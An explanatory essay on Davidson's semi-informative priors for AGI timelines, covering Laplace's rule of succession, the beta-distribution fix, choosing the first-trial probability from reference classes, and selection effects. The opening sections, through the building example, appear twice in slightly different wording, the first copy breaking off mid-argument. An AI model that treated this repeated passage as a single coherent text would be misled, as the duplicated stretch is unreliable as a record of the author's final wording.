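# Semi-informative priors for unprecedented research milestones

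## From Laplace's rule to a semi-informative prior

A semi-informative prior is a starting estimate of when people will reach a research goal that nobody has reached. In statistics, a prior is the probability one assigns before taking some body of evidence into account. A semi-informative prior is based on how hard goals of that kind tend to be, how much effort people have spent on the goal so far, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), developed the method for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. In principle, the method fits any goal whose difficulty is deeply uncertain and whose likely date can't be estimated from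 similar projects. Solving AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, is a candidate.

The method estimates how likely a goal is to be reached by a given time, using only the effort spent on it and the fact that it has not been reached so far. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which is conventionally treated as the start of AI research. Once a year this person learns how much effort researchers have put into the field and that AGI still does not exist, but not what the researchers have built or how close they think they are. Davidson asks what probability this person should put on AGI arriving in the next year, or in the next sixteen.

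### Laplace's rule

Dividing successes by attempts gives a probability of zero for a goal that nobody has reached, this year and every year after. That can't be right for a goal that people might still achieve.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered the reverse of this problem when he asked how confident one should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. Three sunrises in three days do not justify certainty about the fourth. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes Laplace's answer, the rule of succession, as the oldest Bayesian treatment of this kind of inference after Bayes's own.

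The derivation is short. Treat each year of research as a trial, meaning one unit of effort that might have reached the goal. Assume that every trial has the same chance of success, p, and that nobody knows what p is. To express that ignorance, Laplace would have us treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). For any particular p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p, which means integrating it from 0 to 1, gives 1/(n + 1). By the same step the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next trial fails too, given that n have failed already: (n + 1)/(n + 2). What remains is the chance that the next trial succeeds:

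1/(n + 2)

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* proves the general theorem for coin flips, which gives (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) as the chance of heads after M heads and N tails. The formula is easy to remember as the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations.

Davidson begins by applying this to AGI exactly as it stands. From 1956 to 2020 he counts 64 failed years, so the chance of success in the following year is 1/66, or about 1.5%. To get the chance by the end of 2036 one multiplies the chances of failure for the 16 years in between: 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 65/81, or about 0.80. The chance of AGI by 2036 therefore comes out at 20%. (Davidson prints the product with one factor too many, ending at 81/82; the answer is still about 20%.)

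### What goes wrong

Laplace's rule gives far too high a chance of early success, which is easy to miss because 20% doesn't look absurd. Suppose the rule had been applied in 1956, before any attempts had failed. With n = 0, the chance of success in the first year is 1/2. The chance of ten failures in a row is 1/11, so the chance of AGI within the first ten years is 10/11, or 91%. No one in 1956 who knew how ambitious research projects usually go should have believed that.

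Sixty-four years of failure remove much of the early optimism, but Davidson points out that the estimate remains too high. Under Laplace's rule, the record of failure is the only reason for doubt. But ambitious projects rarely succeed in any given year, which was a reason for doubt from the start. Lowering the starting figure to allow for this must also lower the figure for 2036.

The second fault is that the forecast depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. If a trial lasts two years, the first decade contains five trials and the chance of success in that decade is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. If a trial lasts a month, the decade contains 120 trials and the chance is 1 − 1/121, or 99%. As with the first fault, the cause is that the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however short the trial is.

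This second fault mostly affects the early years. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 16 is 19.5% with two-year trials, 19.8% with one-year trials and 20.0% with monthly ones, so anyone who looks only at the 2036 figure will not notice the fault. It still matters, because a rule that gives such erratic answers about the first decade is a poor guide to how surprising the failures in that decade were.

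Using another standard "uninformative" prior does not help much. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight than Laplace's on values of p near 0 and 1, also starts at 50% and implies an 82% chance of AGI in the first ten years. The Haldane prior, which concentrates all the weight at 0 and 1, makes the estimate too low instead, because a single failed year reduces it to zero permanently.

One example Davidson gives for his diagnosis is a building that has stood for a month. Laplace's rule suggests that it will stand for roughly another month, which is silly, since most buildings last far longer. A short note on a public wiki, *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, objects that the example is unfair. According to the note, we should use what we know about other buildings, but someone who had never seen a building could do no better than the naive guess, which would be wrong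 but reasonable. I think the objection is correct about buildings but does not undermine Davidson's case.

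## From Laplace's rule to a semi-informative prior

A semi-informative prior is a starting estimate of when people will reach a research goal that nobody has reached before. A prior is the probability one assigns before taking some body of evidence into account. This one is based on how hard goals of that kind tend to be, how much effort people have spent on the goal so far, and the fact that the effort has not yet succeeded. Davidson (2021) developed the method for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In principle, the method applies to any goal whose difficulty is deeply uncertain and whose likely date nobody can estimate from similar projects.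 One candidate is solving AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to reliably pursue what their developers or users intend.

The method estimates how likely a goal is to be reached by a given time, using only the effort spent on it and the fact that it has failed so far. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which is conventionally treated as the start of AI research. Once a year this person learns how much work has gone into the field and that AGI still does not exist, but not what the researchers have built or how close they think they are. What probability should this person put on AGI arriving in the next year, or in the next sixteen years?

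### Laplace's rule

If people might still achieve a goal that nobody has reached, its probability can't be zero for this year and every later year. The obvious first estimate, successes divided by attempts, gives zero for all of them.

Pierre-Simon Laplace considered the reverse of this problem when he asked how confident one should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. Three sunrises in three days do not justify certainty about the fourth. His answer was the rule of succession, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes as the oldest Bayesian account of such inferences after Bayes's own.

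The derivation is short. Treat each year of research as a trial, meaning one unit of effort that might have reached the goal. Assume that every trial has the same chance of success, p, and that nobody knows what p is. To express that ignorance, Laplace treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). For any particular p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p, which means integrating it from 0 to 1, gives 1/(n + 1). By the same step the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next trial fails too, given that n have failed already: (n + 1)/(n + 2). What remains is the chance that the next trial succeeds:

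1/(n + 2)

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* uses coin flips to prove the general theorem that, after M heads and N tails, the chance of heads on the next flip is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). An easy way to remember this is as the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations.

Davidson begins by applying this to AGI exactly as it stands. From 1956 to 2020 he counts 64 failed years, so the chance of success in the following year is 1/66, or about 1.5%. To get the chance by the end of 2036 one multiplies the chances of failure for the 16 years in between: 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 65/81, or about 0.80. The chance of AGI by 2036 therefore comes out at 20%. (His printed product has one factor too many, ending at 81/82; the answer is still about 20%.)

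### What goes wrong

Twenty per cent doesn't look absurd, but the same rule gives an implausibly high probability when applied in 1956, before any attempt at AGI had failed. With n = 0, the chance of success in the first year is 1/2. The chance of ten failures in a row is 1/11, so the chance of AGI within the first ten years of effort is 10/11, or 91%. Anyone in 1956 who knew how ambitious research projects usually go had good reason not to believe that.

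The 64 years of failure greatly reduce the early optimism, but Davidson argues that the estimate remains too high. Under Laplace's rule, the record of failure is the only reason for doubt. But there was another reason from the start, because ambitious projects rarely succeed in any given year. Lowering the starting estimate to account for this also lowers the estimate for 2036.

The rule's forecast also depends on the length of a trial, and nothing in the problem makes a year the right length. If a trial lasts two years, the first decade contains five trials and the chance of success in that decade is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. If a trial lasts a month, the decade contains 120 trials and the chance is 1 − 1/121, or 99%. An arbitrary choice of trial length should not change the forecast this way. The cause is again the 50% chance of success that the rule assigns to the first trial, however short that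 trial is.

This sensitivity matters mostly in the early years. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 16 is 19.5% with two-year trials, 19.8% with one-year trials and 20.0% with monthly ones, so the choice of trial length barely changes the 2036 figure. The excessive starting optimism is the more serious fault, because it also affects the later forecasts.

Using another standard "uninformative" prior does not help much. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight than Laplace's on values of p near 0 and near 1, also starts at 50% and implies an 82% chance of AGI in the first ten years. The Haldane prior puts all the weight at 0 and 1 and errs in the opposite direction, because a single failed year takes the estimate to zero, where it stays.

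One of Davidson's illustrations of this criticism is a building that has stood for a month. Laplace's rule suggests that it will stand for roughly another month, which is silly, since most buildings last far longer. A short wiki entry, *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, replies that we should use what we know about other buildings, but that the estimate would be reasonable, though wrong, for someone who had never seen one. That seems right, but it only justifies using Laplace's rule for AGI if forecasters are similarly uninformed. They are not, because by 1956 there were centuries of research projects to look at, even if none had quite the same aim.

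### The beta distribution and the four inputs

Davidson's fix keeps Laplace's unknown, constant p but replaces the uniform prior over it with a beta distribution, one of a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve and act like counts of successes and failures from before the real trials began. Larger counts concentrate the distribution in a narrower peak, which represents more confidence about p. The average value of p is α/(α + β), the fraction of successes in those counts. Each failed trial adds one to β, and the result is another beta distribution. Laplace's uniform prior has α = β = 1, and the Jeffreys prior has both at one half.

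It helps to rename the two numbers. Write v for α, the number of virtual successes, and write 1/N for α/(α + β), the probability of success on the very first trial. After n failures the average value of p is α/(α + β + n). Dividing top and bottom by α gives

E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

where E(p) is the probability that the next trial succeeds. With N = 2 and v = 1 this is Laplace's rule again.

In the denominator, N is how hard the goal looked before anyone tried, and n/v is how much harder it looks after n failures. If N is 100 and v is 1, the first 100 failures lower the estimate from 1/100 to 1/200, and another 200 lower it to 1/400. A larger v makes the estimate fall more slowly. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), 100 failures with ten virtual successes only lower the estimate from 1/100 to 1/110.

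Specifying the number of virtual successes, v, rather than the total number of virtual observations keeps the two parts of the denominator separate. If the total is fixed at 20 observations and the first-trial probability is 1/2, ten failures lower the estimate to 1/3, a modest change given how surprising ten failures in a row would be. With the same total and a first-trial probability of 1/500, ten failures lower the estimate to 1/750, even though they were expected. Fixing v at 10 instead gives 1/3 in the first case and 1/501 in the second, so one can revise how difficult one thinks the goal is without also changing how fast one learns from failure.

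A complete forecast needs four choices, which together make up what Davidson calls an update rule:

- The first-trial probability, 1/N. Laplace's value is 1/2. Davidson's central value for AGI is 1/300 per calendar year, which he takes from reference classes, meaning groups of past cases similar enough to be informative about difficulty.
- The number of virtual successes, v. Laplace's value is 1, and Davidson stays between 0.5 and 1.
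- The start date from which to count failures (his term is "regime start-time"). The idea is to pick a moment before which the absence of success tells one very little about the chances afterwards. For AGI his main choice is 1956.
- The trial definition. A trial can be a calendar year, but it can also be a given amount of research work or of computing power, in which case a busy year contains more trials than a quiet one.

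Making these choices using common sense and reference classes produces a semi-informative prior. It is called semi-informative because it uses more information than Laplace's prior, which contains none about research, but less than a forecast that draws on the details of the field.

One objection to assuming a constant p is that research builds on itself, so success is surely less likely in a field's first year than in its thirtieth. Davidson grants that the assumption is unrealistic, but argues that one can ignore the trials and read the formula as a direct statement of uncertainty about how much total effort the goal will take (statisticians call this a beta-geometric distribution). The formula is then acceptable if that distribution is sensible. It isn't sensible for the first few years of a field, because it makes immediate success too likely. The defence is more persuasive for later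 decades, since someone who doesn't know how many steps there are can't rule out that only one remains.

### From one trial to many

For v = 1 there is a simple expression for the chance of success over a longer stretch. After n failures the next trial fails with probability 1 − 1/(N + n), which is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If it does fail, n goes up by one, and the trial after that fails with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1). Multiplying m such terms together, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m) as the chance that all m trials fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

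m/(N − 1 + n + m)

Setting N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16 gives 16/379, or 4.2%, which is Davidson's figure for AGI by 2036 with calendar-year trials. Setting N = 2 gives 16/81 and so recovers Laplace's 20%. (The input of 1/300 and the output of about 4% are easy to mix up. Epoch AI's explainer gives 4% as the first-trial probability, which is a slip.)

The formula also shows how much the record of failure lowers the forecast in each case. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success in a 16-year stretch with no failures behind it is 16/17, or 94%, and 64 failed years bring it down to 20%. With N = 300, the same chance starts at 5.1%, and 64 failed years bring it down to 4.2%. Someone who already expected the goal to be hard learns little from six decades without success. The low forecast comes almost entirely from N, so most of the argument about a semi-informative prior has to be about N.

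Choosing N carefully also removes the dependence on trial length. This involves fixing the chance of success over a definite span of time and working back to N. One of Davidson's examples is a 10% chance over the first 20 years, which requires N − 1 = 180 with yearly trials and N − 1 = 2,160 with monthly trials. The chance of success in the first ten years is then 10/190 with yearly trials and 120/2,280 with monthly trials. Both equal 5.3%, because switching to monthly trials multiplies the numerator and denominator by twelve. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) corrects the same fault in the rule itself.

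The same expression gives the median wait. With v = 1 and no failures yet (n = 0), the chance of success within m trials is m/(N − 1 + m), which reaches one half at m = N − 1. A first-trial probability of 1/300 per year therefore implies that the goal is as likely as not to take more than 299 years. After n failures, the median further wait rises to N − 1 + n. For Laplace's N = 2 this is n + 1, which is the source of the rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a number of years will last for about as many again. For larger N, the rule is badly off until n exceeds N.

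The distribution has such a long tail that the average wait is infinite, which is why the median is the figure to quote. With N = 300, there is a 20% chance that the goal takes more than 1,200 years of effort and a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Little of the mathematics is new. Zabell (1989) traces the rule of succession from Thomas Bayes, Richard Price and Laplace to the generalisations of W. E. Johnson and Bruno de Finetti, and covers the many critics who ridiculed it, including John Venn and John Maynard Keynes. Davidson believes that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap introduced virtual observations, in *The Logical Foundations of Probability*. Carnap's "logical width", the share of all possibilities in which a statement is true, is a close counterpart to the first-trial probability. With v = 1, the framework is mathematically equivalent to one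 of Carnap's priors, c*. Several later writers, among them Raman, Huttegger, and Bernardo and Smith, replaced Laplace's uniform distribution with a beta distribution. As far as a brief search could establish, none of them treated the start date and the definition of a trial as choices open to argument.

Others had also applied this reasoning to AGI before. Effective altruists had discussed Laplace's rule informally, and in December 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released *Predicting AGI*, a working paper by Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen (MIRI 2013). They argued for a Pareto distribution, a long-tailed curve that results from Laplace's rule as the trials are made ever shorter. Their target was slightly different from Davidson's. According to MIRI's announcement, *New Paper*, they were forecasting when it becomes clear how much further progress AGI needs, which they compared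 to an aircraft starting to taxi to the runway rather than taking off.

Fallenstein and Mennen had a good argument against the bell curve. Its tail thins out so fast that, once the expected date has passed, each further year of failure makes success in the following year more likely, which would be strange to believe after 500 years of failure. The Pareto curve avoids this problem, but Davidson does not use it near the start of a field because it makes the chance of success in the second year, after one failed year, equal to the chance of success in the next 30 years after 30 failed ones. The semi-informative prior with N = 300 and v = 1 gives 0.3% and 8.4% for these two chances, which is much more plausible. When failures vastly outnumber N, the semi-informative prior and the Pareto curve become nearly indistinguishable. This is reasonable, because by then the long record of failure is the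 main reason for doubt.

### What the prior leaves out

The person in isolation since 1956 knows some things about AGI and not others, and Davidson draws the line deliberately. The evidence he lets in is of the following kinds:

- A serious scientific field has had AGI as an explicit aim since 1956.
- Science and engineering have a strong record of producing important advances over the last few centuries.
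- Most relevant experts think AGI is possible in principle.
- AGI is an ambitious goal and would probably have a massive effect on society.
- The inputs to the field (years of effort, numbers of researchers, computing power) have a known history and a rough forecast.
- Some forecasts are unreasonable on their face, for instance one that makes AGI ten times as likely in the 2050s as in the 2060s.

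He keeps out everything that concerns how the work is actually going:

- the achievements and methods of AI research, including any comparison between current systems and people;
- estimates of what fraction of the way researchers have come;
- estimates of how much computing power AGI would need;
- comparisons between AI systems and the brain;
- the opinions of AI researchers about dates;
- physical limits and theorems from computer science.

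The line between the evidence the prior uses and the evidence it excludes is not perfectly sharp. The prior uses expert opinion on whether AGI is possible, but not on when it will arrive. Treating AI as a serious field from 1956 onward also relies a little on hindsight, since someone at the time might well have taken it for a passing fad within computer science. But the prior clearly excludes evidence about how close AI has come to AGI, so it would give the same probability whether the systems of 2020 were toys or one step short of AGI.

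This makes forecasts for the next few years too high whenever the goal is visibly some way off. As a crude remedy, someone who was sure in 2020 that AGI would not arrive before 2026 could count those five years as failures in advance, which leaves 11 trials until the end of 2036. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by then falls from 4.2% to 11/379, or 2.9%. Other excluded evidence supported higher forecasts. The surveys of AI researchers available to Davidson in 2021 gave AGI better odds in the coming decades than his prior did.

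A semi-informative prior is useful when the direct evidence it excludes is thin, or when people who look at the same research disagree about whether the goal is near. Once Apple has announced the release date of the next iPhone, for example, using such a prior to predict that date would be a waste of time, because it would ignore the announcement.

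## Setting the first-trial probability from reference classes

Epoch AI points out that the historical record contains too few first-year successes to calculate Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 per year directly. The alternative is to estimate how often comparable goals succeed over several decades and work back from that to N.

### The three steps

Davidson recommends the following procedure:

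1. List several reference classes that might be informative about how long the goal will take. Each class should pick out a different feature of the goal.
2. For each class, use data and judgement to estimate the first-trial probability, or at least to put a limit on it.
3. Weigh the results by how relevant each class seems, either with a formal weighted average or informally.

He illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose that researchers solve 25% of hard computer science problems within 20 years of starting on them. If AGI is a typical problem of this kind, its first-trial probability is 1/61. Suppose also that fewer than one technology per century has automated as much work as AGI would. AGI is only one possible technology of that kind, so its first-trial probability should be below 1/100. Finally, suppose that scientific fields fairly often reach an ambitious milestone after a few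 decades, so AGI should have had more than a 5% chance in its first 50 years. This requires a first-trial probability above about 1/950. A forecaster might then decide that AGI is more like a large collection of computer science problems than like any one of them, give the 1/61 little weight, and settle on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

Data can help with the middle step, but the choice of classes and the weights are matters of judgement.

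### Turning a track record into a value of N

With one virtual success (v = 1), the chance of success within the first n trials is n/(N − 1 + n). Call this chance q. If a reference class supplies a value for q, solving for N gives

N = 1 + n(1 − q)/q

The fraction (1 − q)/q is the odds against success. A 25% chance means odds of 3 to 1 against, so 25% within 100 years gives N = 1 + 100 × 3 = 301, or a first-trial probability of about 1/300. A 50% chance means even odds, so 50% within 50 years gives N = 51, or about 1/50. The formula also reproduces the other figures that Davidson derives in this way:

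| Judgement about the class | N from the formula | Davidson's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% within 50 years | 51 | 1/50 |
| 25% within 20 years | 61 | 1/61 |
| 25% within 100 years | 301 | 1/300 |
| 5% within 50 years | 951 | 1/950 |
| 1% within 30 years | 2,971 | 1/3000 |
| 3% within 100 years | 3,234 | 1/3000 |

Dividing q by n gives too low a first-trial probability. For 50% within 50 years, it gives 1/100, about half the correct figure of 1/51. A known, constant yearly chance would have to be about 1/73 to give a 50% chance over 50 years. Here each failed year lowers the estimate, so it has to start higher, at 1/51, to reach the same total. The error is small when q is small. For 3% within 100 years, dividing q by n gives 1/3,333 and the formula gives 1/3,234.

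### Davidson's four classes

Davidson chose four reference classes from which he could derive a number, rather than looking for the four most relevant to AGI. He describes all of the resulting arguments as fairly weak.

**Goals of a serious scientific field.** Davidson gives the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is explicitly trying to develop. In a supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he calls a technology feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within decades. He argues that such fields have an excellent record, with major advances in areas such as medicine, transport and energy, and lists 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. It would therefore be a mistake to give AI research only a tiny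 chance of achieving one of its central aims in a century of sustained effort.

He derives three figures for the first-trial probability from this. The lower bound is 1/3000, because the chance of AGI should be more than 3% within 100 years, or more than 1% within 30. His conservative estimate is a 25% chance within 100 years, which gives 1/300, and his optimistic estimate is 50% within 50 years, which gives 1/50.

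None of these figures comes directly from the 11 examples. Applying the conversion formula to their median gives 1/76, about four times the conservative estimate. Davidson goes lower to allow for failed attempts, since every technology on the list succeeded. One can estimate roughly how many failures this assumes. The median is 75 years, so at least 6 of the 11 took no longer than that. For 6 successes to make up only 25% of the class, it must contain at least 24 goals, so there must be at least 13 others that fields pursued for a century without success. That seems a reasonable guess. The optimistic estimate is harder to defend, because it gives AGI a median wait of 50 years when even the successful examples have a median of 75. One would have to argue that AGI is easier than they were, or that modern fields progress faster because they employ more people.

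**Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020.** This class is used to check the method. If a serious research effort is enough to give AGI a good chance of success, other transformative technologies with a similar effort behind them should get a similar chance, and the total must not imply an absurd number of breakthroughs. Davidson supposes that ten such technologies were in progress in 2020 and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a ten-year period, so he concludes that the first-trial probability should be below 1/100. If one expects fewer than 0.25 to arrive, his limit is 1/300.

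Simple multiplication gives stricter limits than Davidson's. Ten technologies over ten years make 100 trials, so 0.5 expected successes implies a probability of 1/200 per trial, and 0.25 implies 1/400. Davidson's summary table does not show how he gets from these figures to his own, but both differences would make sense if people had already worked on the ten technologies for about 90 years without success. With N = 100, each technology would then have a 10/199, or 5%, chance of arriving in the next ten years, which makes 0.5 expected arrivals. With N = 300, the chance would be 10/399, or 2.5%, which makes 0.25. This is a reconstruction, but if it were wrong, its match with both figures would be quite a coincidence. For technologies that fields have only recently begun to pursue, the limits should be close to 1/200 and 1/400.

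Davidson thinks this class is highly relevant in principle, because a method that makes unrealistic predictions elsewhere does not deserve trust. In practice, he has very little confidence in the numbers, because the count of ten depends on what one regards as transformative and on whether two related projects count as one technology or two.

**Transformative developments.** Many people are skeptical that AGI will arrive, since it would change so much. Davidson turns this doubt into an upper bound by asking how often any technology has transformed work and society. He assumes that this has happened twice, and that the chance of it happening in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Without the second assumption, two events in 10,000 years would give a rate of 1/5,000 a year. But technology now progresses much faster than it did for most of that time, so modern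 years get a much larger share of the probability, and Davidson's result is 1/130. AGI is only one possible transformative development, so its first-trial probability should be lower.

He finds this class somewhat informative because he believes a technology's impact is related to how hard it is to develop. But very few past developments, and possibly none, have had an impact comparable to AGI's. If AGI would be more transformative than anything before it, a rate based on two lesser events is a poor guide.

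**Notable mathematical conjectures** have the best data of the four reference classes, but Davidson considers them the least informative because he doubts that resolving a conjecture is much like developing AGI. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts found conjectures on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when they were proposed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. The group then estimated what fraction of conjectures remain open at each age using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard statistical method that can use unsolved problems as well as solved ones. A conjecture still open after 40 years counts as 40 years of failure, with no assumption about what happens afterwards.

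An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely. Under this curve, half of the conjectures open at any time will still be open 117 years later, regardless of their age. The corresponding yearly rate is ln 2/117, or about 1/170, which Davidson uses as his estimate of the first-trial probability.

The conversion formula gives 1/118 instead of Davidson's 1/170, because a 50% chance within 117 years makes N equal to 118. Davidson's figure matches the yearly rate at which mathematicians resolve conjectures, but in his framework the estimate falls with each failure, so the median wait becomes 169 years. Using 1/118 reproduces the 117-year half-life but makes the probabilities for the first years too high. The choice hardly matters for AGI, since Davidson thinks one could reasonably differ from any of his numbers by a factor of three or more. It could matter more for alignment,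 if solving alignment is mainly a theoretical problem. Bergal suggests that the conjecture data may be informative about open theoretical problems in AI to the extent that those problems resemble mathematical ones.

The historical rate may also be out of date. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra, an unreleased model, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told the magazine that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". If so, 1/170 is too low for the coming years, although it may still be right for the period of the past failures. Three solutions are not enough to estimate a new rate, especially since we don't know how many problems the model attempted.

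### Settling on 1/300

Davidson did not find it useful to combine these results with a formula. He favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, especially the higher end. If he had to choose one number, he would choose about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thinks values below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be difficult to justify. With v = 1, his preferred range means that someone in 1956 should have expected a median wait of between 99 and 999 years.

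A probability of 1/300 fits the four classes reasonably well. It is the conservative estimate from the class of scientific goals, and it is below the limits of 1/100 and 1/130. The optimistic estimate of 1/50 exceeds both limits, so accepting it requires rejecting two of the other arguments.

Very low first-trial probabilities are much harder to rule out. The only lower bound comes from the class of scientific goals, and it depends on the judgement that AGI deserved at least a 3% chance in its first century. A sceptic who thinks 1% would have been generous gets N = 9,901. Davidson can point to the record of science and engineering, but the sceptic can reply that AGI is much more ambitious than the goals in that record. The conjecture data suggest a higher figure, though a sceptic could fairly cite Davidson's own doubts about their relevance.

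The estimate is also insensitive to the exact wording of the goal. The classes are defined with vague words like "ambitious" and "serious", so a definition of AGI that was slightly easier to meet would probably fall into the same classes and get the same 1/300. This method won't help a forecaster much in distinguishing between two similar milestones.

### Selection effects

Historians of technology write mostly about goals that someone achieved. A reference class based on their work will therefore leave out many goals that people pursued and abandoned, which makes success look more common than it was.

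An invented example shows how much missing failures can matter. Suppose a historian lists 20 goals that research fields have set themselves and finds that the fields reached 10 of them within 50 years. That makes q 50% and N 51. The historian then searches old conference programmes and finds another 20 goals that fields pursued for 50 years without success and that later writers forgot. With 10 successes out of 40, q is 25% and N is 1 + 50 × 3 = 151. Including the missing failures halves q but nearly triples N, because the odds against success rise from 1:1 to 3:1.

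Failures missing from the record distort N proportionally more when the recorded success rate is high. Over the same 50 years, halving q from 80% to 40% raises N more than fivefold, from about 14 to 76, while halving it from 10% to 5% only about doubles N, from 451 to 951.

Abandoned goals are hard to count, even when one can find them. If a field set a goal fifty years ago but gave up after ten, counting fifty years of failure makes the goal look harder than the evidence shows. The Kaplan–Meier method counts only the ten years, but it assumes that abandoned goals had the same prospects as those people kept pursuing. This is doubtful for research, because people are more likely to give up on a goal when it looks hopeless.

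Lists of famous open problems have the opposite fault. A conjecture that someone proves within a month rarely becomes famous, so the list contains too many hard problems and the success rate looks too low. Bergal acknowledges this bias in the AI Impacts data, along with one in the other direction. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, so the list may be missing old failures. No one has estimated the size of either effect, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 1/170.

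Choosing a class of problems that have long gone unsolved also risks counting the same evidence twice. N should not reflect the goal's own past failures, since the n/v term already accounts for them. If every problem in the class went unsolved for at least 50 years, N already reflects 50 years of failure, and adjusting for those years again makes the forecast too low. Someone who chose N for AGI in 2021 without a reference class could make the same mistake, because they knew AGI had not arrived in 64 years and may have picked a larger N than they would have in 1956.

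### Reference class tennis

Forecasters call an estimate based on similar past cases an "outside view", and one based on the details of the case an "inside view". Good evidence supports the outside view in everyday planning. *Inside/outside view* describes an experiment in which students who visualised how, when and where they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Students who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so thinking about the details had made students more optimistic but no faster.

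The economist Robin Hanson argues that forecasts about the distant future should use reference classes for the same reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side picks a class that suits its conclusion and neither can show that the other's class is wrong. *The Outside View isn’t magic* describes a similar stalemate over whether a particular example belongs in a class.

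The same could easily be done with AGI. Davidson's reviewers suggested several other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. People have achieved one of these six, so q is 1/6, and if we assume they had been trying for 2,500 years, N is 12,501. Another suggestion was the time between the first idea of a technology and its realisation. Computers took about a century from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, and a 50% chance within 100 years gives N = 101. The two values of N differ by a factor of more than 100. Agreeing on a class might not settle the argument either, because the reviewers' other example of a slow realisation was flight, which took from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers.

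Some critics would trust a reference class only if the new case resembles its members at least as much as they resemble one another. This year's Christmas shopping easily passes that test with past years as the reference class, because it is much like last year's. AGI does not clearly pass for any of Davidson's classes, and it certainly fails for mathematical conjectures, which resemble one another far more than they resemble AGI.

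Asked how to choose a reference class, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman deferred to Bent Flyvbjerg, an expert on the subject at Oxford, and guessed that Flyvbjerg would recommend using more than one (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting*, 2023). If the classes give similar statistics, the estimate is probably about right; otherwise, it needs more thought. Davidson's procedure also uses several classes, and adds weights.

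Weights reduce the disagreement because neither side can rely entirely on its favourite class. Suppose one person favours a class that gives 1/50 and another favours a class that gives 1/3000. If each gives 80% weight to their own class and 20% to the other's, their averages are 1/62 and 1/234. Their estimates differed by a factor of 60 and now differ by a factor of less than four. It is also clearer that their remaining disagreement is about how relevant each class is.

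The result depends on which average one uses. With equal weights on 1/50 and 1/3000, averaging the probabilities gives 1/98, averaging the values of N gives 1/1525, and the geometric mean is 1/387. Averaging the probabilities is correct for the first trial if the weights are one's probabilities that each class is the right guide. As trials fail, the weights should shift toward 1/3000, because failures are stronger evidence against 1/50. Davidson reached 1/300 by informal judgement, so he didn't have to choose an average, but this makes his figure harder for others to reproduce.

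Weighting also doesn't remove the subjective choice behind the problem, because someone still has to decide which classes to include. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that deciding which events are similar requires some prior idea of similarity, and that there is no clear way to judge between different ideas. If all the classes omit abandoned goals, the average will have the same bias. Agreement between the classes is also less reassuring when one person has interpreted all of them, as Davidson did, than when the statistics come from independent sources.

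### Is there a first trial?

A commenter on Epoch AI's explainer objected that the "first trial" isn't clearly defined, and that it makes even less sense to give it a probability that affects all later trials. The commenter argued that the earliest attempts at any invention have essentially no chance, and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have produced an electric light bulb even if thousands of them had worked on it for centuries. Another commenter replied that Thomas Edison's search for a filament was a series of trials, since he tested thousands of materials without knowing which would work. The first commenter accepted this for Edison's experiments but not for the much longer history of electric lighting.

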